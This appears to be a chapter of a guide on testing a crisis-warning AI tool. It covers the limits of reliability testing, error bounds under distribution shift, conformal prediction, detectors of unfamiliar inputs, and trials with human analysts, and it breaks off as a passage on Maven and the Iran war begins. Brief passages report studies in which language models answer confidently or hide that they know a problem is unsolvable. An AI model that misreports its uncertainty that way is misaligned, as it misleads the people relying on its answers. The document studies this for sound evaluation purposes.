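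### What testing alone cannot show

Safety engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that this requirement is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

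They then considered an observer who begins with no relevant knowledge and watches the system run for t hours without failure. For that observer, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next t hours. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times as strict. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

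Other evidence helps less than we might hope. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten systems, and all of them met their targets. An observer who knows nothing else would put the chance that the next one will too at (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%, which is far from near-certainty. Engineers can also build two versions separately and hope that they won't fail together, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore uses bounds that don't assume independence. If the tool and the ministry's analysts each miss 40% of crises, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16% of crises. Without evidence of independence, that figure could be anything from 0% to 40%.

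Some software is very reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and the evidence came from many copies in daily use. Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what anyone can know before software has been used that much. An observer may also start with strong confidence in a design, but needs scientific grounds for it.

No ministry needs a crisis-warning tool that fails only once in a billion hours, but testing becomes impractical at a much lower standard. To show that the tool gives fewer than one wrong answer in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 correct answers in a row, which is 62 years of monthly forecasts for 40 countries. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. In theory, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month. The crisis-warning tool is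 slow in this way, and a computer could run it on thousands of past months in an afternoon, but there are too few real crises with known outcomes to test it on.

### Three bounds for untested conditions

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the failure rate rises if those inputs become more common. To bound the rate in new conditions, testers have to limit how much the population can change. Each formula below does this differently. A "case" is an input together with its correct answer.

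| Assumption about the cases in use | Formula | The tool, from a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the test is at most d | test error + d | d = 0.1: 4% + 10% = 14% |
| No kind of case is more than r times as common as in the test | r × test error | r = 3: 3 × 4% = 12% |
| A share q is of a wholly new kind, and the rest are like the test | (1 − q) × test error + q | q = 0.1: 3.6% + 10% = 13.6% |

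Total variation distance is the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any one event. An error by the tool is one such event, so if the distance is at most 0.1, the probability of error can rise by at most ten percentage points from one population to the other.

The second bound works because the error rate is a sum over the kinds of case that the tool gets wrong. If none of them becomes more than three times as common, the sum can at most triple. The bound is suited to a new mix of familiar cases. In the earlier example of press freedom, months without a free press became four times as common, so the bound was 16%, while the actual error rate was 10%. The bound doesn't cover new kinds of case, because they would be infinitely more common than before.

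For the third bound, the testers assume that the tool gets every new case wrong. This bound is slightly below 14% because the new cases replace a representative tenth of the old ones, including some that the tool got wrong. Under the first assumption, the new cases might replace only cases that the tool got right.

The 4% is also uncertain. If its upper confidence limit is 6% after allowing for linked months, the three bounds become 16%, 18% and 15.4%. All exceed the 5% error rate that always answering "no" would have had in the test, so they don't show that the tool would be useful.

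A bound on overall error can also be almost useless for crises, which make up only 5% of country-months. If every crisis were of a new kind, the total variation distance would still be only 0.05. The tool could then miss every crisis and have an overall error rate of about 7%, well inside the bound of 14%. Testers should therefore apply the formulas to crises separately. The tool missed ten of 24, or 42%. If the distance between old and new crises is at most 0.1, the miss rate is at most 52%. If a tenth of crises are of a new kind, it is at most 48%. If some kinds of crisis could be three times as common, the formula gives a useless bound of 125%.

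### Using reports from the new domain

A ministry often has plenty of reports from a new country before it knows how events there turned out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far such unlabelled data can help. They note that nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from a finite sample without restricting the kinds of population involved. They replaced it with a narrower measure, based on the set of models that the developers are willing to consider:

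new error ≤ old error + disagreement shift + λ + sampling margin

To find the disagreement shift, the testers measure how often each pair of models in the set disagrees in the old domain and in the new one, then take the largest change. They don't need correct answers to do this. If the largest change comes from two models that disagree on 3% of old months and 9% of new ones, the shift is 6 percentage points. The tool's bound is then 4% + 6% + λ, or 10% + λ, before the sampling margin.

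The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single model in the set could achieve. If one rule works well in both domains, λ might be 2% and the bound 12%. After a concept change, such as the army's new role at polling stations, perhaps no rule suits both the old months and the new ones, so λ might be 50% and the bound 60%. The reports could look identical in both situations. To calculate λ, the testers need correct answers from the new domain.

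The sampling margin is also a problem. Even for a very simple set of models, each a weighted sum of nine variables, the published formula gives a sampling margin above 200% with 480 unlabelled country-months from each domain, which alone makes the bound useless.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found a more practical method. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the tool on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Suppose the critic disagrees with the tool on 1% of old months and 12% of new ones. The bound on the tool's error rate for new months is its 4% error rate on old months, plus the 11-point difference in disagreement, plus a sampling margin of about 7.5 points (for 2,400 old and 480 new independent months), or about 22.5% in total.

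The method depends on the assumption that, from old cases to new ones, the system's disagreement with the truth grows no more than its disagreement with the critic. In tests on shifts in 11 image datasets, one version of the bound held 99% of the time for models trained in the ordinary way, and was on average 15 percentage points from the true error. Four methods that only estimate the error came closer, within 7 to 11 points, but underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. The bound was less reliable for models trained to make old and new images look alike, because that training hides differences from the critic.

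Later papers have looked for weaknesses in this approach. *ODD* (2025) refines the bound by considering where the old and new domains overlap. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the bound's accuracy depends on how well the testers estimate the disagreement, and a badly trained critic will find too little disagreement. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) observes that most estimates of accuracy without labels rely on signals from the model under test, and proposes a general-purpose model as a second source. That should help with unfamiliar images, but less with a secret change in an army's orders, which neither model could see.

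### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each answer. Suppose a version of the tool predicts the number of deaths in a country next month, and the ministry wants a range that contains the true number 90% of the time. The simplest form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 past country-months that the developers did not use for training.
2. Record how far the tool's prediction was from the actual number of deaths in each.
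3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 40 deaths.
4. For each new month, report the prediction plus or minus 40. A prediction of 60 deaths becomes a range of 20 to 100.

In general, with n past cases and a target of 1 − α, the testers rank the past errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This works because the new month's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. That chance is the same for any model, though a poor one will produce wide ranges.

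The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent cases from one population meet this requirement, but successive months of a single war do not, because their order matters.

The 90% is also an average over all months. Since only 5% are violent, the ranges could miss the true number in every violent month and still meet the target. The ministry could calibrate on crises alone, but with only 24 crises, the strongest guarantee it could get is 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. For 97%, the formula requires the 25th smallest of 24 errors, which doesn't exist, so the range has to include every possible number. For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is answering "yes or no", which amounts to withholding an answer.

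Under distribution shift, the guarantee weakens by an amount that testers can bound. If all the old cases come from one population, and the new case comes from another at a total variation distance of 0.1, coverage is at least 80% instead of 90%, by the same argument as for the error rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, also allow the old cases to differ from one another, and give each a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. If the cases are independent, and dᵢ is the distance between the populations that produced old case i and the new case, then:

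loss of coverage ≤ 2 × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) ÷ (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose 20 of the 99 months are recent, with a distance of 0.02, and the other 79 are older, with a distance of 0.12. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most about 20 percentage points, so only 70% coverage is guaranteed. If the testers give the older months a weight of 0.1, the loss is at most about 9 points, and the guarantee rises to 81%. This weighting usually makes the range wider, because the range then depends mainly on fewer cases. In data on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

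Electricity use changes gradually, so recent months are a good guide, but after a coup there may be no comparable months. In that case, the testers would have to reduce every weight almost to zero, and the range would include every possible number of deaths. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound means little unless the testers have a prior reason to think that the weighted distances are small.

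Researchers have begun to adapt the method to language models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to old questions whose meaning is close to that of the new ones. When the subject changed on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, this weighting kept coverage closer to its target than the standard method did. It offers little protection against a concept change, because similar questions can then have different answers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines changes in the model itself. A ministry that calibrates its ranges on one version of a model can't assume they still hold after the supplier updates it.

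Han and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases from the new domain are needed to avoid making an assumption about the shift. To guarantee 90% coverage for violent and quiet months separately, with 95% confidence, the ministry would need at least 42 independent labelled cases of each. With fewer, the method would have to include every possible answer to stay valid. Quiet months are easy to collect, but collecting 42 violent ones would take more than eight years at the old rate.

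### Why some assumption is always necessary

Suppose every report from a new country is unlike anything in the test. The tool might answer all of them correctly or get all of them wrong. The ministry would have the same test results and the same new reports in either case, so it couldn't tell which was true. A bound that holds in both cases must allow for an error rate of 100% on these reports.

More reports don't help, because they describe the inputs more exactly but don't reveal the answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that testers can't determine accuracy in a new domain from labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled data from the new one unless they assume limits on the kind of shift. Han and colleagues prove a similar result for conformal prediction. Rosenfeld and Garg, whose own method gives some of the best results, call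 bounding error under shift "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

They also answer the objection that bounds are pointless. The true error rate is rarely as high as it could be, because in most domains nobody chooses the correct answers to defeat the model. If somebody did, we would see systems with an accuracy of exactly zero. This argument is strong for photographs but weaker for war, where an enemy may study the system and choose the cases it gets wrong.

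### Choosing and defending the assumption

The testers should choose the formula based on what could change. If they expect familiar kinds of month in new proportions, they can assume a limit on how much more common any kind becomes, using the past as a starting point. For example, if months without a free press have never more than doubled in frequency from one year to the next, a threefold limit has some support. If the testers expect events without precedent, they need to assume a limit on the share of such cases, and historians may be better placed than statisticians to suggest a figure.

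The ministry can also work backwards from the error rate it can tolerate. If it can tolerate 10%, then starting from 4%, it can accept a total variation distance of up to 0.06, kinds of case becoming up to 2.5 times as common, or a share of new cases up to 6.25%. The analysts can then debate whether fewer than one month in 16 will be of a kind new to the tool. If they can't agree, the ministry should see the bound for each side's figure.

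The testers can use new reports to refute an assumption, but not to confirm it. They can train a classifier to tell old reports from new ones, then test it on equal numbers of old and new reports that it hasn't seen. If the total variation distance is 0.1, no classifier can be right more than 55% of the time on average. If the testers' classifier is reliably right 80% of the time, the distance is at least 0.6, and the bound on the tool's error rate rises from 14% to at least 64%. A poor result proves little, since the classifier can't detect concept change.

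The testers can also check the bounds against past shifts. When they held out whole regions, the tool's error rate was about 8%, which is within all three bounds. They should repeat the comparison for each region and year and count how often a bound fails. This check only covers changes as large as those in the file, so it can't reassure a ministry worried about a larger one.

The best defence is to test the tool in the new domain, which requires a weaker assumption. If the tool gives 50 independent answers there and three are wrong, the ordinary binomial calculation bounds its error rate in that domain at about 15%, regardless of how it performed in the old one. The ministry still has to assume that cases in the coming months will be like those 50.

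The testers should report that they can't give a bound when an opponent can choose the cases, when the classifier separates old cases from new ones almost perfectly and no correct answers have arrived for the new ones, or when the only argument for an assumption is that it produces an acceptable number. For the crisis-warning tool, this includes months when a government plants false reports or the army has just taken on a new role. The entry for those months should read "no bound below 100%", so that nobody applies the 4% to them by default.

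## Detecting unfamiliar cases and withholding an answer

When a case is unlike anything in the test, nobody can put a useful bound on the chance of error. The system can still avoid a mistake by abstaining, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person. To abstain, it needs a detector, which is software that flags cases outside the operating conditions or unlike the past data.

A withheld answer also has to look different from a "no". If the crisis-warning tool shows only an alarm or a blank screen, a minister will mistake a withheld answer for a prediction that no crisis is coming.

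### How detectors work

The simplest detector compares measurements with written limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. The car measures light, fog, rain and its speed, and software sorts each reading into a defined range, such as "heavy rain" for at least 0.77 cm an hour. The software then combines the readings with evidence about the model and its data into a single confidence score.

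Each flag from a rule comes with a reason, so an analyst who reads "only 120 news reports this month" knows what is wrong. But rules cover only conditions that somebody thought to write down and can measure.

A second method measures how far a new case is from the known ones. Suppose the crisis-warning tool counts reports of protests and reports of arrests, which usually rise and fall together. A month with many protests and hardly any arrests is strange, even if neither count is unusual alone. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. For two measurements x and y, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with correlation ρ between them:

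distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, a month two standard deviations above average in both protests and arrests has a distance of about 2, while a month two above in protests and two below in arrests has a distance of about 9. Other detectors estimate how densely past cases surround the new one. Still others train a network to compress and rebuild familiar cases, then flag any case it rebuilds badly.

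A third method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability, and the detector flags a case when the highest probability is low. This can fail because the probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels the model has, so a model with no label for ambulances may label one a school bus with 97% probability. Hodge and colleagues, in their review of detection methods for safety assurance, describe a comparison of several confidence-based scores. No score was best on every dataset and model, but the simplest, the highest probability, did best overall.

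Developers can also train several models and flag cases where the models disagree, though those trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut.

### Coverage and the threshold

All of these methods except the simplest rules produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system stops answering. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

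A stricter threshold normally lowers both. Suppose the crisis-warning tool gives a confidence score with each answer, and the testers try two thresholds on its 2,400 country-months.

| Threshold | Months answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answered | Violent months answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 100% | 96 | 4% | 120 |
| Moderate | 2,160 | 90% | 43 | 2% | 70 |
| Strict | 1,680 | 70% | 17 | 1% | 20 |

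The strict threshold cuts the error rate by three quarters, but mainly by withholding answers in the months the ministry cares about. The tool sends 100 of the 120 violent months to the analysts, along with 620 quiet ones. In the remaining months, always answering "no" would be wrong only 1.2% of the time, so the tool adds almost nothing. A tester should therefore report coverage separately for crises.

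The right threshold for withholding an answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the delay of an analyst's review. If the review takes one day and always gives the right answer, and a wrong answer from the tool does as much harm as 20 lost days, the tool should answer only when its chance of error is below 1 in 20. This rule requires reliable estimates of that chance, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research showing that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the subject changes.

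The paper also warns that limiting the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, as methods based on conformal prediction can do, is not the same as limiting the error rate among answered questions. If a system answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets ten wrong, it has given wrong answers to 1% of all questions but 10% of those it answered.

### Three detectors on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of detector on the task of locating the runway in images of an aircraft's landing approach. The first applied rules to the aircraft's position and angle, but couldn't check the weather because the data didn't record it. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and quantity of edges, and flagged values that were extreme compared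 with those of the training images. The third compared the model's internal activity with its activity during correct detections.

The team reports errors as shares of all 2,212 test images. The results look worse when converted to coverage and the error rate among answered images.

| Detector | Coverage | Error among answered | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
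| None | 100% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Rules | 79.5% | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| Input properties | 80.9% | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal activity | 89.4% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% | 31.1% |

Together, the detectors caught nearly half of the model's errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate among the images that were still answered fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues conclude that the detectors reject too many good results for safety-critical use. The detectors were deliberately simple, and better ones exist, but the same comparison with random rejection is worth making whenever a supplier advertises the share of errors caught.

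The team then damaged the images artificially. The input detector caught every error on images with added noise, because it rejected nearly all of those images. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The detector that read the model's internal activity did better on ordinary images, but it caught about 6% of the errors under heavy noise.

### Three false flags for every true one

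The ministry's written conditions include a data check that 95% of held-back cases would pass, so about 5% of familiar months will fail it. Suppose that 2% of the months in use are unfamiliar and the detector flags 90% of those. In 10,000 months, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

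The detector flags 6.7% of all months, and 27% of its flags are correct. Coverage, the share of months answered, is 93.3%, and roughly 0.2% of the answered months are unfamiliar. In a year of 480 country-months, the analysts would get about 32 flags, nine of them correct, and the detector would miss one unfamiliar month.

That is a good detector, yet its users see nearly three false flags for every true one. After a few months, they may start approving flagged answers without looking. If they do this with half of all flagged answers, 90 of the 180 true flags have no effect. The share of used answers that concern unfamiliar months then rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, even though the detector's test results stay the same.

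A stricter standard for raising flags might help. Suppose it cuts false flags to 1% of familiar months and detection to 70% of unfamiliar ones. The analysts then get 238 flags in 10,000 months, 59% of them true, but the number of unfamiliar months that go unflagged triples to 60. The original setting is safer if analysts examine every flag, but the stricter one may be safer if they don't.

A sudden rise in flags is a reason to re-examine the whole domain, not only the flagged cases. If a regional war raised the share of unfamiliar months to 20%, the detector would flag 22% of all months, and 82% of those flags would be correct.

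The 90% detection rate is the least certain figure in the example. Testers can measure false flags on ordinary past data, but to measure detection they need unfamiliar cases, which they have to choose themselves. The rate is also hard to check in use. Of the 9,330 months answered, 20 are unfamiliar, so an analyst who reviewed answers at random would have to read about 470 to expect to find one.

Hodge and colleagues stress that a tool won't necessarily get an unfamiliar case wrong. Most of its errors may be on familiar cases. If the tool is wrong in 4% of familiar months and half of unfamiliar ones, its overall error rate is 4.9% without the detector and 4.1% among the months it answers with the detector. The detector removes most of the extra risk from unfamiliar months but doesn't reduce the 4% error rate in familiar ones.

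### Whether language models know when they don't know

Most customers can't inspect a commercial language model's internal activity, so they mostly rely on asking it how sure it is. In mid-2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer (0.105), but five models did worse than random guessing would. Models tended to say 25% on unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, which suggests that they can recognise an obvious gap in their knowledge.

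Gaps are harder to recognise when the answer exists but is difficult to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models folders of financial documents and 41 questions of the kind a junior analyst might get. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, the models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. The original grading had marked some correct answers wrong, and a provisional regrading lowered the figure to about 50%. No model declined to answer, but the format required an answer and the scoring gave no credit for abstaining, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if invited to abstain.

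The models also differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, so a confidence threshold that works for one may be useless for another. In the original grading, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 81% of the cases where it gave a confidence of 90 or more, and its average confidence in those cases was 98. Claude Fable 5 was right in 89% of such cases, with an average confidence of about 94.

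Disagreement between different companies' models is another useful warning sign. Agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the models miss the same questions more often than chance would predict. Sánchez found a correlation of 0.43 in which questions the models got right, which fell to 0.21 after regrading.

A tester can also ask a model the same question several times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a model that gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for a researcher's birthday. Differing answers like these suggest that the model is guessing, but identical answers are much weaker evidence that it is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

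A model may answer a question even when it has some indication that it can't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution, but their responses often didn't state this. Both results are more than a year old, and models have changed a lot since.

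The usual explanation is that training and tests reward guessing, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) makes this case. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the Nature article proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and an abstention scores t. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is only 0.60. Four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that never answered.

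Moon looked more closely at 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and not to the stakes. Larger models may do better, but frequent abstention doesn't show that a ministry's model abstains in the right cases. A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, like those in AbstentionBench, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

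The ministry could instead adjust the model's stated confidence to fit past results, then apply the threshold in its own software. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than with the simple line in the prompt. An adjustment fitted to past crises may fail in the same way on a new kind of crisis.

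### Why no detector catches everything

A detector that checks only inputs cannot catch concept change, such as the army's new role at polling stations. It also cannot catch ordinary-looking reports that a government has planted.

Detectors can also miss inputs that really are new. Hodge and colleagues say that detecting new cases that resemble familiar ones is an open problem, and that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which novel samples the testers choose. They cite a model that detected such images with over 90% accuracy, but it had been given the names of the unfamiliar categories. An analyst could not give a detector the name of a crisis that nobody has imagined.

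*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that this difficulty is partly fundamental. In general, no method trained only on familiar cases is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, as the data grow, for every kind of unfamiliar case it might meet.

The clearest reason is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can look alike. Suppose that months with troops in the capital but no protests make up 10% of familiar months and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of all months are unfamiliar, then 10,000 months include 980 familiar ones of this kind and 100 unfamiliar ones, so a detector makes fewer mistakes by flagging none of them. If half of all months are unfamiliar, the counts are 500 and 2,500, and it makes fewer mistakes by flagging them all. The training data contain only familiar months and look identical in both situations,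 so no method can learn from them whether to flag these months.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. The same team's *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the results to detectors that only have to rank cases from more to less familiar. But the proofs don't rule out a good detector for a particular job. Detection is learnable, for example, when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. The practical advice is to design a detector for each setting rather than expect a universal one.

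Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory is too pessimistic, given that detection "works reasonably well in practice". Several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary between situations. This is more encouraging for engineers with plenty of data than for a ministry that can't tell in advance whether 24 crises are enough.

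### Checking against outcomes

The remaining safeguard is to compare the tool's answers with actual outcomes once they are known. This can reveal a concept change, but only after the tool has made some mistakes.

Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's performance over time as well as its inputs. They describe statistical process control, a method for separating ordinary variation from a real change, which the ministry could apply to the tool's monthly errors. With 40 answers a month and an error rate of 4%, the tool averages 1.6 errors a month. If errors are independent, five or more in a month would occur by chance about once in four years, so five is a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

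Suppose the error rate doubles to 8%. The chance of five or more errors in a month is 21%, so the trigger takes nearly five months to occur on average. The ministry's ground truth arrives three months after each month ends, so the analysts would learn of the change about eight months after it began. If the outcomes took two years to settle, they would learn of it after about two and a half years, and the rules might have changed again by then.

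Crises are much harder to monitor than overall errors. Suppose the ministry investigates whenever the tool misses all five new crises in a year. A tool that catches 60% of crises would miss all five only 1% of the time, so there would be few false alarms. But a tool whose recall had fallen to 20% would miss all five only a third of the time, so the ministry would probably go on trusting it for another year or two. Analysts who follow the countries closely may notice a changed rule long before it shows up in the statistics.

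The tool should also record the monthly answers it withholds, without showing them to decision-makers. Otherwise the record covers only the months that passed the detector, and nobody can check whether the flags were justified. If the withheld answers are as accurate as the published ones, the ministry can relax the threshold. If they are much worse, there is evidence from the analysts' own countries that the flags are worth the analysts' time.

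## Trials with analysts and the decision to allow use

The scores so far measure the crisis-warning tool working alone. In a ministry, an analyst decides whether to believe each alarm, and the minister acts on what the analyst says. CSET therefore advises commanders to assess the person and the machine as a single system. A tool with good scores can still worsen good analysts' judgments if they trust it when it is wrong.

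### How people use a machine's answer

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of AI on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The study also included a task designed to be hard for the model, in which a spreadsheet suggested one conclusion and interview notes another. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

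A current model would probably solve that task. But every model gets some cases wrong, and in a poorly understood domain nobody knows beforehand which ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got sound advice. The others got advice in which researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice, although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to criticise a model's output. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

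Users can also fail to benefit from a model that is right, so testing the model alone can overstate how much it will help them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 British adults on ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

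*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. AI systems now match very good forecasters on many short-term questions, so adding an analyst could lower accuracy on those. But the analyst may still be the only one to notice that a case is unfamiliar.

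In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained analysts. The finding still suggests that a short introductory course could leave users overconfident. In the consultants' experiment, those who were first taught to write prompts did worse on the misleading task than those who weren't.

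### A trial for the crisis-warning tool

The ministry needs to compare analysts alone, the tool alone and analysts using the tool, all on the same cases. The testers could proceed like this:

1. Choose past months that the tool has not trained on, and disguise the names and dates so that analysts don't remember what happened.
2. Give each analyst half of the cases with the tool's answer and half without, at random, and never the same case twice.
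3. Include easy cases and a few in which the tool is confidently wrong.
4. Impose the deadline and workload that analysts will have in practice.
5. Record each answer, the time it took and which reports the analyst opened.

If half of the tool's answers were wrong, analysts would soon stop trusting it, and the trial would understate automation bias. So the misleading cases have to be rare, and studying them takes many analysts or many cases. Suppose 30 analysts each work through 40 cases, of which four are misleading. That gives 120 answers on misleading cases, half of them from analysts using the tool. With only 60 answers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, even if the answers are independent.

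The time limit in a trial matters as much as the cases. If the ministry is buying the tool to cut a two-hour review to ten minutes, a trial that gives analysts two hours tests a different way of working.

Suppose the trial gives these results. A correct alarm raises the share of analysts who predict violence from 70% to 90%. When the tool wrongly predicts no violence, it lowers that share from 45% to 25%. In quiet months, analysts without the tool raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Analysts with the tool raise one in half of the quiet months when the tool gives a false alarm, and in 3% of those when it doesn't.

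The testers can apply these shares to the tool's earlier results. In the original test it caught 72 violent months and missed 48, so analysts alone would catch 0.70 × 72 + 0.45 × 48 = 72 of the 120. With the tool they would catch 0.90 × 72 + 0.25 × 48 = 76.8, or 64%. In unfamiliar regions the tool caught only 36 and missed 84. If analysts alone still catch 72 there, and the tool shifts their catch rates by the same 20 points, they would catch 7.2 more of the months the tool caught and 16.8 fewer of the months it missed.

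| | Analysts alone | Tool alone | Analysts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar regions: violent months caught | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Familiar regions: quiet months with a false alarm | 5% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Unfamiliar regions: violent months caught | 60% | 30% | 52% |
| Unfamiliar regions: quiet months with a false alarm | 5% | 5% | 5.4% |

With the same users, the tool improves both figures in familiar regions and worsens both in unfamiliar ones. A correct alarm helps analysts find violent months as much as a miss hinders them, so the tool helps overall only where it detects more than half of those months itself.

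The ministry could change the procedure instead of the software. Analysts would write down their own estimate first, and the tool could raise it but never lower it. If alarms still had the same effect, analysts in familiar regions would catch 0.90 × 72 + 0.45 × 48 = 86.4 violent months, or 72%. False alarms would also become more common, occurring in about 6% of quiet months. This procedure should have its own trial, since analysts who know the tool's answer is coming may put less work into their first estimate.

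### Maven and the school at Minab

The best-known recent dispute about people's trust in a military AI system concerns the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the system's role in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action.

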